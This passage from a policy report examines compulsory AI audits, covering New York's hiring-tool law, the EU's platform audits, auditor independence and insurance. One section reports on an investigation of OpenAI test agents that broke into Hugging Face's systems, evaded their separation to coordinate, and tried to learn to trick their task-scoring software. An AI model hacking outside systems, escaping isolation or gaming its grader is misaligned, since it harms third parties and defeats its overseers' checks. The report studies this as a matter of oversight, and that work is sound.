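If the hospital group from the earlier example were in New York, the law would cover its use of the hiring tool, because the group rejects everyone who scores 70 or less. If the group instead gave the score a weight of 30%, and experience and qualifications 35% each, the law would not cover its use of the same software. The nurse who scored 68 could not tell which way the group had used the score.

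The employer is responsible for the audit, even though the vendor usually knows more about the tool. Several employers can rely on the same audit if each one that has past data of its own contributes it. The auditor must not have helped to develop or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The rules require impartiality but no particular training.

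### Calculating an impact ratio

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If an employer interviews 40% of the women who apply and 60% of the men, the ratio for women is 40 ÷ 60, or 0.67. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Asian women.

Federal agencies that enforce employment law generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) says in its guidance that the law does not require employers to act on a poor result, although laws against discrimination still apply. An employer could therefore publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool, but a rejected applicant might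 use the figure in a lawsuit.

When a tool produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can miss disparities at the employer's actual cutoff. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to the hospital group, and 500 of each score above the median of 55, the impact ratio is 1.00. But if the hospital group interviews only applicants who score above 70, and 300 men and 150 women do, it interviews women at half the rate of men.

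The law also covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so an auditor could follow it exactly and never discover that the hiring tool disadvantages older applicants.

### Why nobody can count the missing audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues recruited 155 students to look for audits as a job seeker might. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They and the researchers found 18 employers with a posted audit and 13 with a notice to candidates, but only 11 with both. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the rates may differ for other kinds of work.

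Wright and colleagues explain why the 373 employers with no posted audit did not necessarily break the law. An employer might not use such software, or might not give it enough weight for the law to apply. It might have posted the audit deep in its website, or still be looking for an auditor. It might also have broken the law, through ignorance or deliberately. The researchers use the term "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell these cases apart.

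They also wrote to employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also describes employers abandoning the tools, even though the city was not enforcing the law. Dropping the tools may have protected some applicants from biased software, but nobody knows whether the human recruiters who replaced it were fairer.

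Interviews with auditors suggest that some of the missing audits exist. In a companion study by Groves and colleagues, summarised by Wright and colleagues, several audit providers described clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Auditors also thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule. These are auditors' impressions rather than a count, but they are consistent with clients withholding poor results, since nearly all the published results in the early sample were above 0.8.

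Employers have a plausible reason to withhold a bad result. The maximum fine is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so Wright and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.67 would help the person suing. A lawyer might reasonably decide that posting the audit was the greater risk, especially if nobody was looking for the audit.

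### What the posted audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They spent hundreds of hours and found 44 reports, covering 116 audits of particular tools and jobs. The city kept no public collection, and some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

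In this larger sample, 53% of audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8, so employers did not hide every unfavourable figure. Each audit contains many ratios, and most of them could still be above 0.8.

The ratios are hard to trust, however, because 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. The rules let auditors leave these applicants out of the calculation if they report how many they left out. Gerchick and colleagues tested how much this could matter by assuming that everyone with missing data belonged to a single group.

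Their method works as follows for an employer that selected 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and assessed another 50 people whose sex it did not record.

| Assumption about the 50 people | Women selected | Women's selection rate | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as the rules allow | 40 of 100 | 40% | 0.67 |
| All women, all rejected | 40 of 150 | 27% | 0.44 |
| All women, all selected | 90 of 150 | 60% | 1.00 |

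The same audit could be consistent with either equal treatment or a severe disparity. Under this extreme assumption, the true ratio could have been below 0.8 for 70% of the published ratios that the researchers had enough information to check. That share fell to 28% when they assumed that applicants whose race or sex was not recorded had the same mix of race and sex as the others. The true share is probably closer to 28%, but that still leaves a lot of uncertainty for a test whose main purpose is to produce a number.

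Some audits had little connection with real hiring. The rules allow "test data" when an employer has too few past applicants, and 16% of reports used it. In at least one, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which tests the arithmetic but not how the tool treats applicants.

Most reports used data from real applicants, but the data was often pooled from several employers. A hospital group could post an audit that included few or none of its own applicants, and readers usually could not tell. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules largely let auditors decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

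### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

DCWP had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt, who work for DCI, a company that sells these audits, write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting.

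All 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had already published an audit. So the most systematic check the city had made left out the employers most likely to be ignoring the law.

DCWP otherwise relied mainly on complaints. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, gives the Comptroller's count as two complaints in two years. When the Comptroller's staff tested the complaints line, 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

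A better telephone line would help only a little, because before complaining the nurse would have to know that software had scored her, that the hospital group relied on the score enough for the law to apply, and that no valid audit existed.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The first point is weak because it had not looked for any. The agency accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to improve its handling of complaints, consult the city's technology office and monitor whether employers renewed their audits, but declined to create a process for finding violations that nobody had reported.

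Enforcement may have become stronger since then. Sam Levine, formerly a senior official at the Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP's commissioner in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and an interest in algorithmic decisions. The firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) described enforcing existing laws as central to Levine's AI strategy.

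The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. The study is worth doing because the audits posted so far cannot show whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination.

### The EU's audits of very large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms, many of which use AI to recommend posts and find illegal content, so their auditors have to examine these systems. The strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designates them by name, so a company can't exempt itself.

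Under Article 37, each designated company must have an independent auditor assess at least once a year whether it has met its duties under the Act. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) notes that the auditor must provide "a reasonable level of assurance". In financial auditing, that term means high but not absolute confidence.

Unlike New York's auditors, the EU's must reach a verdict. The three possible opinions, quoted in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), are "positive", "positive with comments" and "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable for them. The company publishes the audit and a separate report on what it has done about the recommendations.

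The 19 companies in the first round published their audits in late 2024. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of them. KPMG's *Regulation to reality* reports that 18 of the 19 overall opinions were negative. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026) names Wikipedia as the exception.

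For the second round, in late 2025, Compact counts 19 negative opinions, one positive with comments (Snapchat), and one positive (Stripchat). It found no published report for two other designated companies, Temu and XNXX.com. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* reports that duties on content moderation received the most negative opinions.

These totals overstate how severe the auditors were, because a company can receive a negative overall opinion for failing one duty while passing many others. The auditors were much gentler on the most important duties, those in Articles 34 and 35, which require companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as threats to public health, elections and fundamental rights. Albert read all 19 first-round audits and found that most conclusions on these articles were positive or positive with comments. Only the auditor of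 X, formerly Twitter, gave any negative ones.

Auditors mostly checked procedure. They confirmed that a company had a documented process for assessing risks and had linked each risk to a countermeasure. They seldom judged whether the company had found the right risks or the countermeasures worked.

A company must assess the risks of a new feature before launch if the feature is likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search each recommended a clearer policy on when such an assessment is needed. None named a feature that the company should have assessed but hadn't. Doing so would have required the auditor to decide what counted as critical.

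The auditors had some excuse, because nobody had settled what counts as an adequate assessment. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that some of the benchmarks in the audits came from the platforms. It describes disclosing these benchmarks as useful, since outsiders can at least dispute them.

### Auditors who withheld their opinions

In the first round, auditors declined to give conclusions on systemic risk for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The Commission was already investigating all four on that subject. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO had advised auditors to withhold conclusions in many such cases, because the Commission might have evidence the auditors had not seen. Albert suspects they also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them.

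Auditors have fair reason to be cautious when evidence is missing, but they can still report what they found and state the limits of what they saw. If they stay silent whenever a regulator is investigating, the public gets no audit findings on the companies that raise the most concern.

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, did not follow the group's advice and gave negative conclusions on systemic risk during an open investigation. FTI reported, for example, that X had claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but could not produce it. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, partly because the Commission might reach a different view. X then hired BDO for the second round, and BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

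Changing auditors was legal, and some other EU rules require it periodically to protect independence. But only two of the 19 companies changed auditors between the rounds, and one of them was X, which had received the most critical audit. The change removed the criticism from X's latest report, though how much a client's power to choose and pay its auditor affects results in general is a wider question.

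### What researchers and regulators made of the audits

Researchers have found similar weaknesses in other parts of the audits. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, studied the audit reports on 19 platforms and search engines and found serious problems in how auditors verified companies' published data about themselves. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examined early audits of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found inconsistent methods and uneven technical depth in the parts on AI-driven systems.

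Auditors differed even on fairly simple duties. Platforms must let users declare that a post is advertising and must show that declaration to other users. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared the audit reports on eight platforms for this duty and found large differences in what they documented. A reader could not easily tell whether one platform did better than another or whether its auditor had merely written more.

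Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* was more favourable, calling the first reports a step forward because companies and their auditors had never published such a comprehensive account of how the platforms worked. This is compatible with the criticism, since even a mediocre audit can reveal facts that a company would otherwise have kept private.

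It is less clear that the audits changed how companies behave. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* compared the companies' own risk assessments across the two rounds and found no substantive progress on elections and civic debate. The first audits may have come too late to influence the second assessments much. But if auditors mainly ask for clearer paperwork, companies have little reason to rethink the risks.

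The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency duties. It relied on its own legal findings, as it does in all such decisions, so the fine is not evidence that the audits work. Its investigation into X's compliance with systemic-risk duties was still open then, and the Commission had not formally addressed whether auditors may withhold their opinions during an investigation.

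### Which failures a narrower duty would cure

Compulsory audits had three problems in New York and the EU, and these need different remedies. In New York, outsiders could not tell which employers the law covered, and nobody systematically looked for missing audits. In both places, many completed audits provided little information about whether people were safe or fairly treated.

A narrower duty can remove most of the uncertainty about who is covered, provided that an authority names the companies. The Commission can keep a list of two dozen platforms, whereas New York could hardly list every employer that gives a score more weight than anything else. But a narrow duty without a public list could leave the same uncertainty. The computing power used to train a model is not normally public, so a company might be the only one to know that it had crossed the threshold in Illinois's law or the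 FRONTIER Act.

New York could also reduce the uncertainty without narrowing its law. It could require each employer to declare whether it uses screening software and how much weight it gives the result, even if the employer believes the law does not apply. Officials could then check a sample of these declarations.

Missing audits are also much easier to notice when few are due. Anyone with the EU's list could see that two reports were missing in late 2025, though the companies may have had a good reason. Missing reports would be just as easy to spot if the duty covered ten frontier developers. For a duty that covers many employers, Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish them in one place. With those audits and the declarations, a computer could list the overdue audits, but the agency would still need enough staff to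 pursue them.

The EU's experience is good evidence that requiring fewer companies to be audited does not make the audits informative. The companies were few and mostly rich, and they mainly hired some of the world's largest audit firms, yet the conclusions on systemic risk were largely about paperwork. New York, by contrast, had an exact formula, but the data were poor and the audits gave no verdict. A useful audit needs reliable evidence and a standard that a company can fail.

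The yearly audits in Illinois and the FRONTIER Act could easily turn out like the EU's, because they too test companies against the companies' own frameworks. Covering fewer companies would help indirectly by letting the few available auditors spend longer on each one and officials read every report. But officials would also have to tell auditors what counts as an adequate risk assessment, which the Commission had not clearly done after two rounds of audits.

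## Whether auditors stay honest when the client pays

Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary audit firm, earns $1 million a year from auditing Halden. Larkfield will probably keep the contract if it finds nothing serious, but Halden can hire another firm next year if Larkfield reports that its safeguards fail. This can affect the report even if nobody offers a bribe. Larkfield might run the easier tests, accept a vague answer, or describe a serious fault as an opportunity for improvement.

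X's change of auditors after a critical report fits this worry, but we can't tell from one company's decision how common the problem is or how to solve it. There is better evidence from other industries, including an experiment with pollution auditors in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by a firm they hire and pay. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different arrangement, carried out with the state's pollution regulator.

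The old system had safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for an inaccurate report. But plants reported paying an average of about $480 for an audit, while proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about $800. Auditors were apparently skipping some measurements and inventing the results for them.

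The sample was all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 at random for the new system, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These were the "back-checks".
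- In the second year, an auditor earned between $700 and $1,050 per audit, depending on how closely its readings matched the back-checks.

Near the end, the colleges also back-checked a sample of the other 240 plants without warning their auditors. The researchers could then compare reported pollution with a second measurement under both systems.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
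| Dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for dust in the air, but the back-checks found that 59% did. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, although the dust readings show that some auditors were still understating pollution. Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come simply from choosing more honest firms.

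About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. This estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because an honest report was most likely to get them punished. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% when it was less than one and a half times the limit. An honest AI audit might change little if no regulator acts on it.

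Duflo and colleagues tested the four measures as a bundle, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise the bonus. They also argue that the measures depend on one another. For example, back-checks would help less if a plant could still replace a strict auditor with a lenient one.

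Some AI tests would suit this system well. If Larkfield reported that Halden's safeguards blocked 99% of dangerous requests, a second team could send new requests to the same version of the model and compare the results. Halden would have to keep that version available. Other findings, such as whether employees feel free to report a problem, would be harder to repeat.

Swapping auditors would also be harder. A pollution auditor spends about a day at a plant on each of three visits, while Larkfield might need months to understand Halden's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in fields where getting to know a client is expensive.

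### Whether accreditation is enough

Gujarat's auditors were officially certified and still filed false reports. The European scandal over breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) is another warning against relying on an auditor's official status.

PIP sold its implants with a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body that PIP had hired. In 2010, French inspectors discovered that PIP was using cheap industrial silicone. According to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, TÜV Rheinland had visited PIP eight times in ten years, always with advance notice, and had never examined the company's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. The patient who sued argued that checking delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud.

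The court held that EU law did not generally require a notified body to make unannounced visits, test products or examine business records, but that the body had to act on signs of a problem. The EU has since required unannounced visits to device manufacturers at least once every five years.

The fraud shows how a qualified body can certify a company's procedures and miss what the company is really selling, though one case can't show whether the fee made TÜV Rheinland lenient, since the rules may have required too little. Suppose Halden gave one customer a version with fewer safeguards. Larkfield would be more likely to notice if it could arrive unannounced and compare the tested version with records of what customers were using.

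Accreditation may work better if somebody also inspects the auditors' work. The PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American public companies, does this, and the companies still pay their auditors. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some of them in countries that kept PCAOB inspectors out. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business. They also reported more weaknesses in financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. Other differences between the countries may explain part of the result, since access to inspection was not assigned at random.

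Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after Congress created the PCAOB and tightened other rules. The firms that left tended to be worse, and their former clients generally got better audits from their replacements. Accounting probably benefited overall, because it had many other firms. AI auditing has far fewer specialists, so a regulator might have to train weak auditors as well as remove them.

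Inspection has not made every auditor careful either. In 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, PCAOB staff found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The staff choose many audits because they are risky, so the share across all audits is probably lower. Inspecting AI auditors can probably improve the audits that clients pay for, but will leave many faults.

### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

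An auditor that takes no fee may still depend on the company for access. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let outside researchers study how the agents had behaved.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports findings from six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, from the non-profit Redwood Research, joined them under contract. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack, mainly to learn how to trick the software that scored their tasks.

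The investigators were unusually open about the terms:

- METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.
- OpenAI set the dates under investigation. Its own inquiry and its planned fixes were out of scope.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100.
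- OpenAI commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of the emphasis and tone in response.

The reviewers stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report said so. They also disclosed that METR relies on good relationships with AI companies, and that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were affected by worry that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. They stood by their conclusions, but Larkfield would feel much the same pressure over next year's contract.

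Free credits create less temptation than a fee, because METR cannot use them to pay salaries. METR also refuses funding from AI companies and donations from employees of frontier developers. But it relies on free credits for much of its other work. A small organisation would struggle to replace $400,000 in credits if a company withdrew them, since that is almost as much as AVERI, a non-profit that promotes frontier audits, plans to spend per employee in a year.

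The credits also paid for the use of an AI model that had a conflict of interest. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the investigators used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although a version of that model had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them. Greenblatt called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI.

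Ghanem and Al-Bander propose scoring an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three things: who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the system under audit, and who could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three scores. An AI reviewer from the same model family would probably score 0 for shared technology, so more independent funding would not raise the overall grade. The investigators would also need another company's model, or enough people to recheck the important findings.

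Some evidence suggests that METR assessed OpenAI independently. METR describes alarming behaviour by OpenAI's agents and is frank about the gaps in its report. OpenAI invited the team back twice, partly to give it more complete data. But readers have no equivalent of Gujarat's back-checks. An equivalent would require a second team with the same access.

The investigation was not an audit in the strict sense, because it did not judge OpenAI against a standard. METR had said in an older statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that it had not meant to claim it had audited anything. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates air crashes. The reader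 suggested requiring this by law after serious incidents if companies would not agree to it.

### Changing who chooses and pays

The simplest remedy is to ban payment that depends on the audit's result, as California's SB 813 does for the organisations it covers. Under such a ban, Halden could not offer Larkfield a bonus for a clean report. But Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor may still expect favourable findings to bring more work.

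Brundage and colleagues therefore also want to limit how much an auditor depends on any one client. Other fields often cap a client's share at 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least seven equally valuable clients to keep each below 15%. With only ten such developers, at most one firm could do this. They accept that AI may need a higher limit, though auditors could also take on other kinds of work.

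Cooling-off periods address the risk that individual auditors will be judging former colleagues or hoping for a job at the company. Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period both before a developer's former employee can audit it and before an auditor can go to work for a developer they audited. They would still let a recent employee help with a narrow technical task, since few people have the right skills, but not lead the audit. Lead auditors could not directly own shares in the company, and everyone else on the team would have to disclose any they own.

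People who inspect auditors need similar rules. KPMG hired former PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits inspectors planned to examine. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined KPMG $50 million in 2019. An AI regulator that relied on surprise back-checks would have to prevent similar leaks of its plans.

These rules all leave Halden free to choose its auditor. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) would take that choice away. Leading developers would pay into a common fund run by an independent non-profit. The fund would select and pay the assessors, and the non-profit would rotate them after a set period.

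Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at roughly $10 million to $50 million. Halden spends an average of $8.3 billion a year on AI. If all of that counted as capital spending on general-purpose AI, Halden would owe about $4.2 million. That would pay for several moderately thorough audits, which Brundage and colleagues estimate cost $1 million each.

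Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to start the fund. Contributions would be voluntary, so a company that disliked its assessors could stop paying. A compulsory levy would solve this problem.

Their model is TÜV, a group of German inspection bodies that grew out of an association business owners founded after a boiler explosion in 1865. TÜV Rheinland, which certified PIP, belongs to the same tradition, so a fund would still need somebody to check its assessors' work.

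A regulator could instead assign auditors itself, which would be closest to the Gujarat system. It would keep a list of qualified firms, pick one at random for each developer, pay it a fixed fee from a levy, and have another team repeat a sample of the tests. The EU already does part of this in one narrow case, where the European Commission assigns the notified body and the provider pays.

Back-checks would need more staff. The earlier estimate for ten frontier developers was 80,000 hours of auditing a year, or 53 auditors. Repeating a fifth of the work would require 11 more auditors, assuming it took a fifth of the time.

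The draw would also have to exclude firms with a conflict of interest. Larkfield could not audit the controls it had designed for Halden, and several other firms might have similar ties, so very few might remain. Halden could reasonably object to giving its secrets to a firm it did not choose, though the risk of a leak would be lower if the auditors worked on Halden's premises. Politicians might try to influence the regulator, but a random draw would be harder to influence than an official's choice.

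Assigning auditors, paying them centrally and back-checking their work has the strongest evidence behind it, though that evidence comes from one Indian state and a different industry. A trial would also be manageable with only ten developers. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any payment model yet. In January 2026 they called for progress on alternatives by the end of the year, but Illinois's law and the FRONTIER Act both let developers choose their auditors.

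### Paying for vigilance

How an auditor earns its fee matters, as does who pays it. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies this with a mathematical model of regulatory markets, Clark and Hadfield's scheme of licensed private regulators.

In the model, each private regulator chooses whether to be careful or careless. Being careful costs it 1 unit and gives it a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company. Being careless costs nothing but gives it no chance of catching one. Companies can see the regulator's choice before they decide whether to neglect safety. Neglecting safety would help them reach the market sooner but could cause a disaster.

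The government offers a regulator 1.2 units for each company it regulates, and can pay this in two ways. A "bounty" goes only to a regulator that catches unsafe behaviour. A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back from one that missed unsafe behaviour. The table shows what a regulator earns if companies behave safely only when their regulator is careful.

| Payment | Careful regulator | Careless regulator |
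|---|---|---|
| Bounty | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| Vigilant | 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 | 0 |

Bounties fail because a careful regulator deters misconduct, so it has nobody to catch and cannot recover its costs. Under vigilant payments, a regulator is paid for preventing misconduct and loses the payment if companies take advantage of its carelessness.

For this to work, the payment *g* must exceed *c* ÷ (1 − *p*²), where *c* is the extra cost of being careful and *p* is a careless regulator's chance of catching an unsafe company. With *c* = 1 and *p* = 0, any payment above 1 is enough. If a careless regulator caught half the unsafe companies, the payment would have to exceed 1.33.

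Bova and colleagues then simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that tended to copy their more successful peers. With bounties, the regulators became careless and companies behaved as if there were no regulation. With vigilant payments, many regulators became careful and unsafe behaviour fell, though it did not disappear. A single government regulator with the same 60% detection rate prevented more unsafe behaviour, but also slowed companies down more often when the risk was too low to justify it.

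These results depend on the strong assumptions that the government can force every company to use a regulator, that companies can tell how careful a regulator is, and that the government can find out what the regulator missed. In the model, companies also do not shop for a lenient regulator. Bova and colleagues recognise that companies might pay more for favourable treatment, but they leave collusion and capture to future work. The model therefore gives a good reason to avoid bounties, but it does not show that vigilant payments would keep an auditor honest if the client chose the auditor.

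The Gujarat bonus similarly rewarded auditors for accuracy rather than for finding pollution. In AI auditing, it is hard to discover what an auditor missed. If Larkfield overlooked a way to make Halden's model help with a biological weapon, years might pass before anyone noticed, and Larkfield would keep its money. Back-checks would find at least some of these mistakes sooner.

### Compulsory insurance

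AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that independent verification organisations have a reason to be lenient if developers select and pay them. It proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead, so that whoever assesses the risk has money at stake.

Halden would need an insurance policy that paid people harmed by its models. Before setting a price, the insurer might send Larkfield to examine Halden's safeguards. If Larkfield's report was too favorable, the insurer would charge too little and could lose money on claims. The insurer would therefore want an accurate report, and could offer Halden a lower price for fixing any faults Larkfield found.

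Insurers have played this role before. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) describes how American fire insurers founded the body that writes many fire-safety codes, and how car insurers funded the institute whose crash tests influenced vehicle design. The Institute for Law and AI says that insurers may pay for safety measures their customers would neglect. A fire-resistant house also protects the neighbours, which benefits an insurer that covers the whole street. Similarly, an insurer of several AI developers might pay for a new safety test that all of them could use.

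Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests making developers share liability for one another's catastrophic failures. They might then insure one another and check each other's safety, as many large American law firms have done through jointly owned insurers. Developers know the technology well, but they would have a reason to exaggerate a rival's faults or to keep quiet about a weakness they all shared.

The main objection is that insurers lack the information to set a sensible price. CSIS points to missing data on how often AI causes losses and how large they are. Insurers also can't easily see which models a customer uses or whether its controls work. Many are preparing to stop covering AI risks, and state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from business policies. If no insurer would cover Halden, a compulsory insurance law would effectively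 shut it down unless the government offered cover. CSIS recommends a national database of AI incidents, which would help insurers price common losses but would be of little use for catastrophes that have not happened yet.

AI losses may also arrive all at once. Fire insurers can cover thousands of houses because most won't burn in the same year. If thousands of businesses use Halden's model, a single fault could affect all of them on the same day.

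The largest losses also exceed any available policy. According to CSIS, specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, and OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover. Suppose Halden had the same $300 million and a 0.1% chance each year of causing $50 billion in damage. The expected harm would be $50 million a year, but the insurer would expect to pay only $300,000 of it. A $1 million audit that halved the risk would prevent $25 million in expected harm but save the insurer only $150,000, so the insurer would not pay for it.

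A larger compulsory minimum would help if insurers could raise the money. CSIS proposes a government backstop for the most extreme losses, similar to the American scheme for nuclear accidents. The backstop would make cover easier to find, but insurers would have less reason to prevent losses the government had agreed to pay.

Insurance also depends on courts making somebody pay. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* argues that insurers cannot price AI risk without rules on who is responsible for harm. Even with clear rules, an insurer has little reason to look for harm that never leads to a claim. If the nurse never learns why the hospital group rejected her, she won't sue, and the hiring tool's unfairness will cost the insurer nothing.

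Insurance also doesn't guarantee that anyone inspects the insured company. CSIS estimates that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, and notes that insurers never developed a reliable way to verify their customers' security. It recommends licensing independent verification organisations to give AI insurers better information. Larkfield would then still audit Halden, but for an insurer that wanted to know about Halden's faults. If the damage could far exceed the policy limit, a regulator would have a stronger reason than the insurer to hire Larkfield.

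## Whether auditors need a shared list of risks first

Competent auditors with no reason to please their clients can still write reports that nobody can compare. Suppose a user tells Halden's chatbot that he is thinking about suicide, and over several weeks the chatbot encourages him. Larkfield records this as harmful content. A second audit firm records it as unhealthy dependence on a machine. A third firm, which Halden hired to look for catastrophic risks, leaves it out. Someone who read all three reports might think they were about different products.

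The argument for agreeing on a risk taxonomy before requiring audits has four steps:

1. An audit compares evidence with criteria.
2. The criteria name the risks a company must control, so they determine what evidence the auditor collects.
3. Auditors with different lists collect different evidence, or file the same finding under different names.
4. Nobody can then compare their conclusions, add them up or fairly use them to decide which company to penalise.

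People also use the same word for different risks. In *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), Slattery, Saeri and colleagues point out that "privacy" can mean that a model doesn't leak its training data, or that a citizen is free from government surveillance. Two auditors could therefore both report that they had checked privacy without running any of the same tests.

Laws and accreditation schemes need to use the same names for risks. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to earn "specialty endorsements" for particular kinds of work. If Larkfield's endorsement covered the misuse of models, and the regulator treated the suicide case as a social effect, it would be unclear whether Larkfield could audit that case. A regulator can define an assessor's scope fairly precisely, as the EU does with its codes for notified bodies, but those codes cover products and technologies rather than harms.

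### Five lists of AI risks

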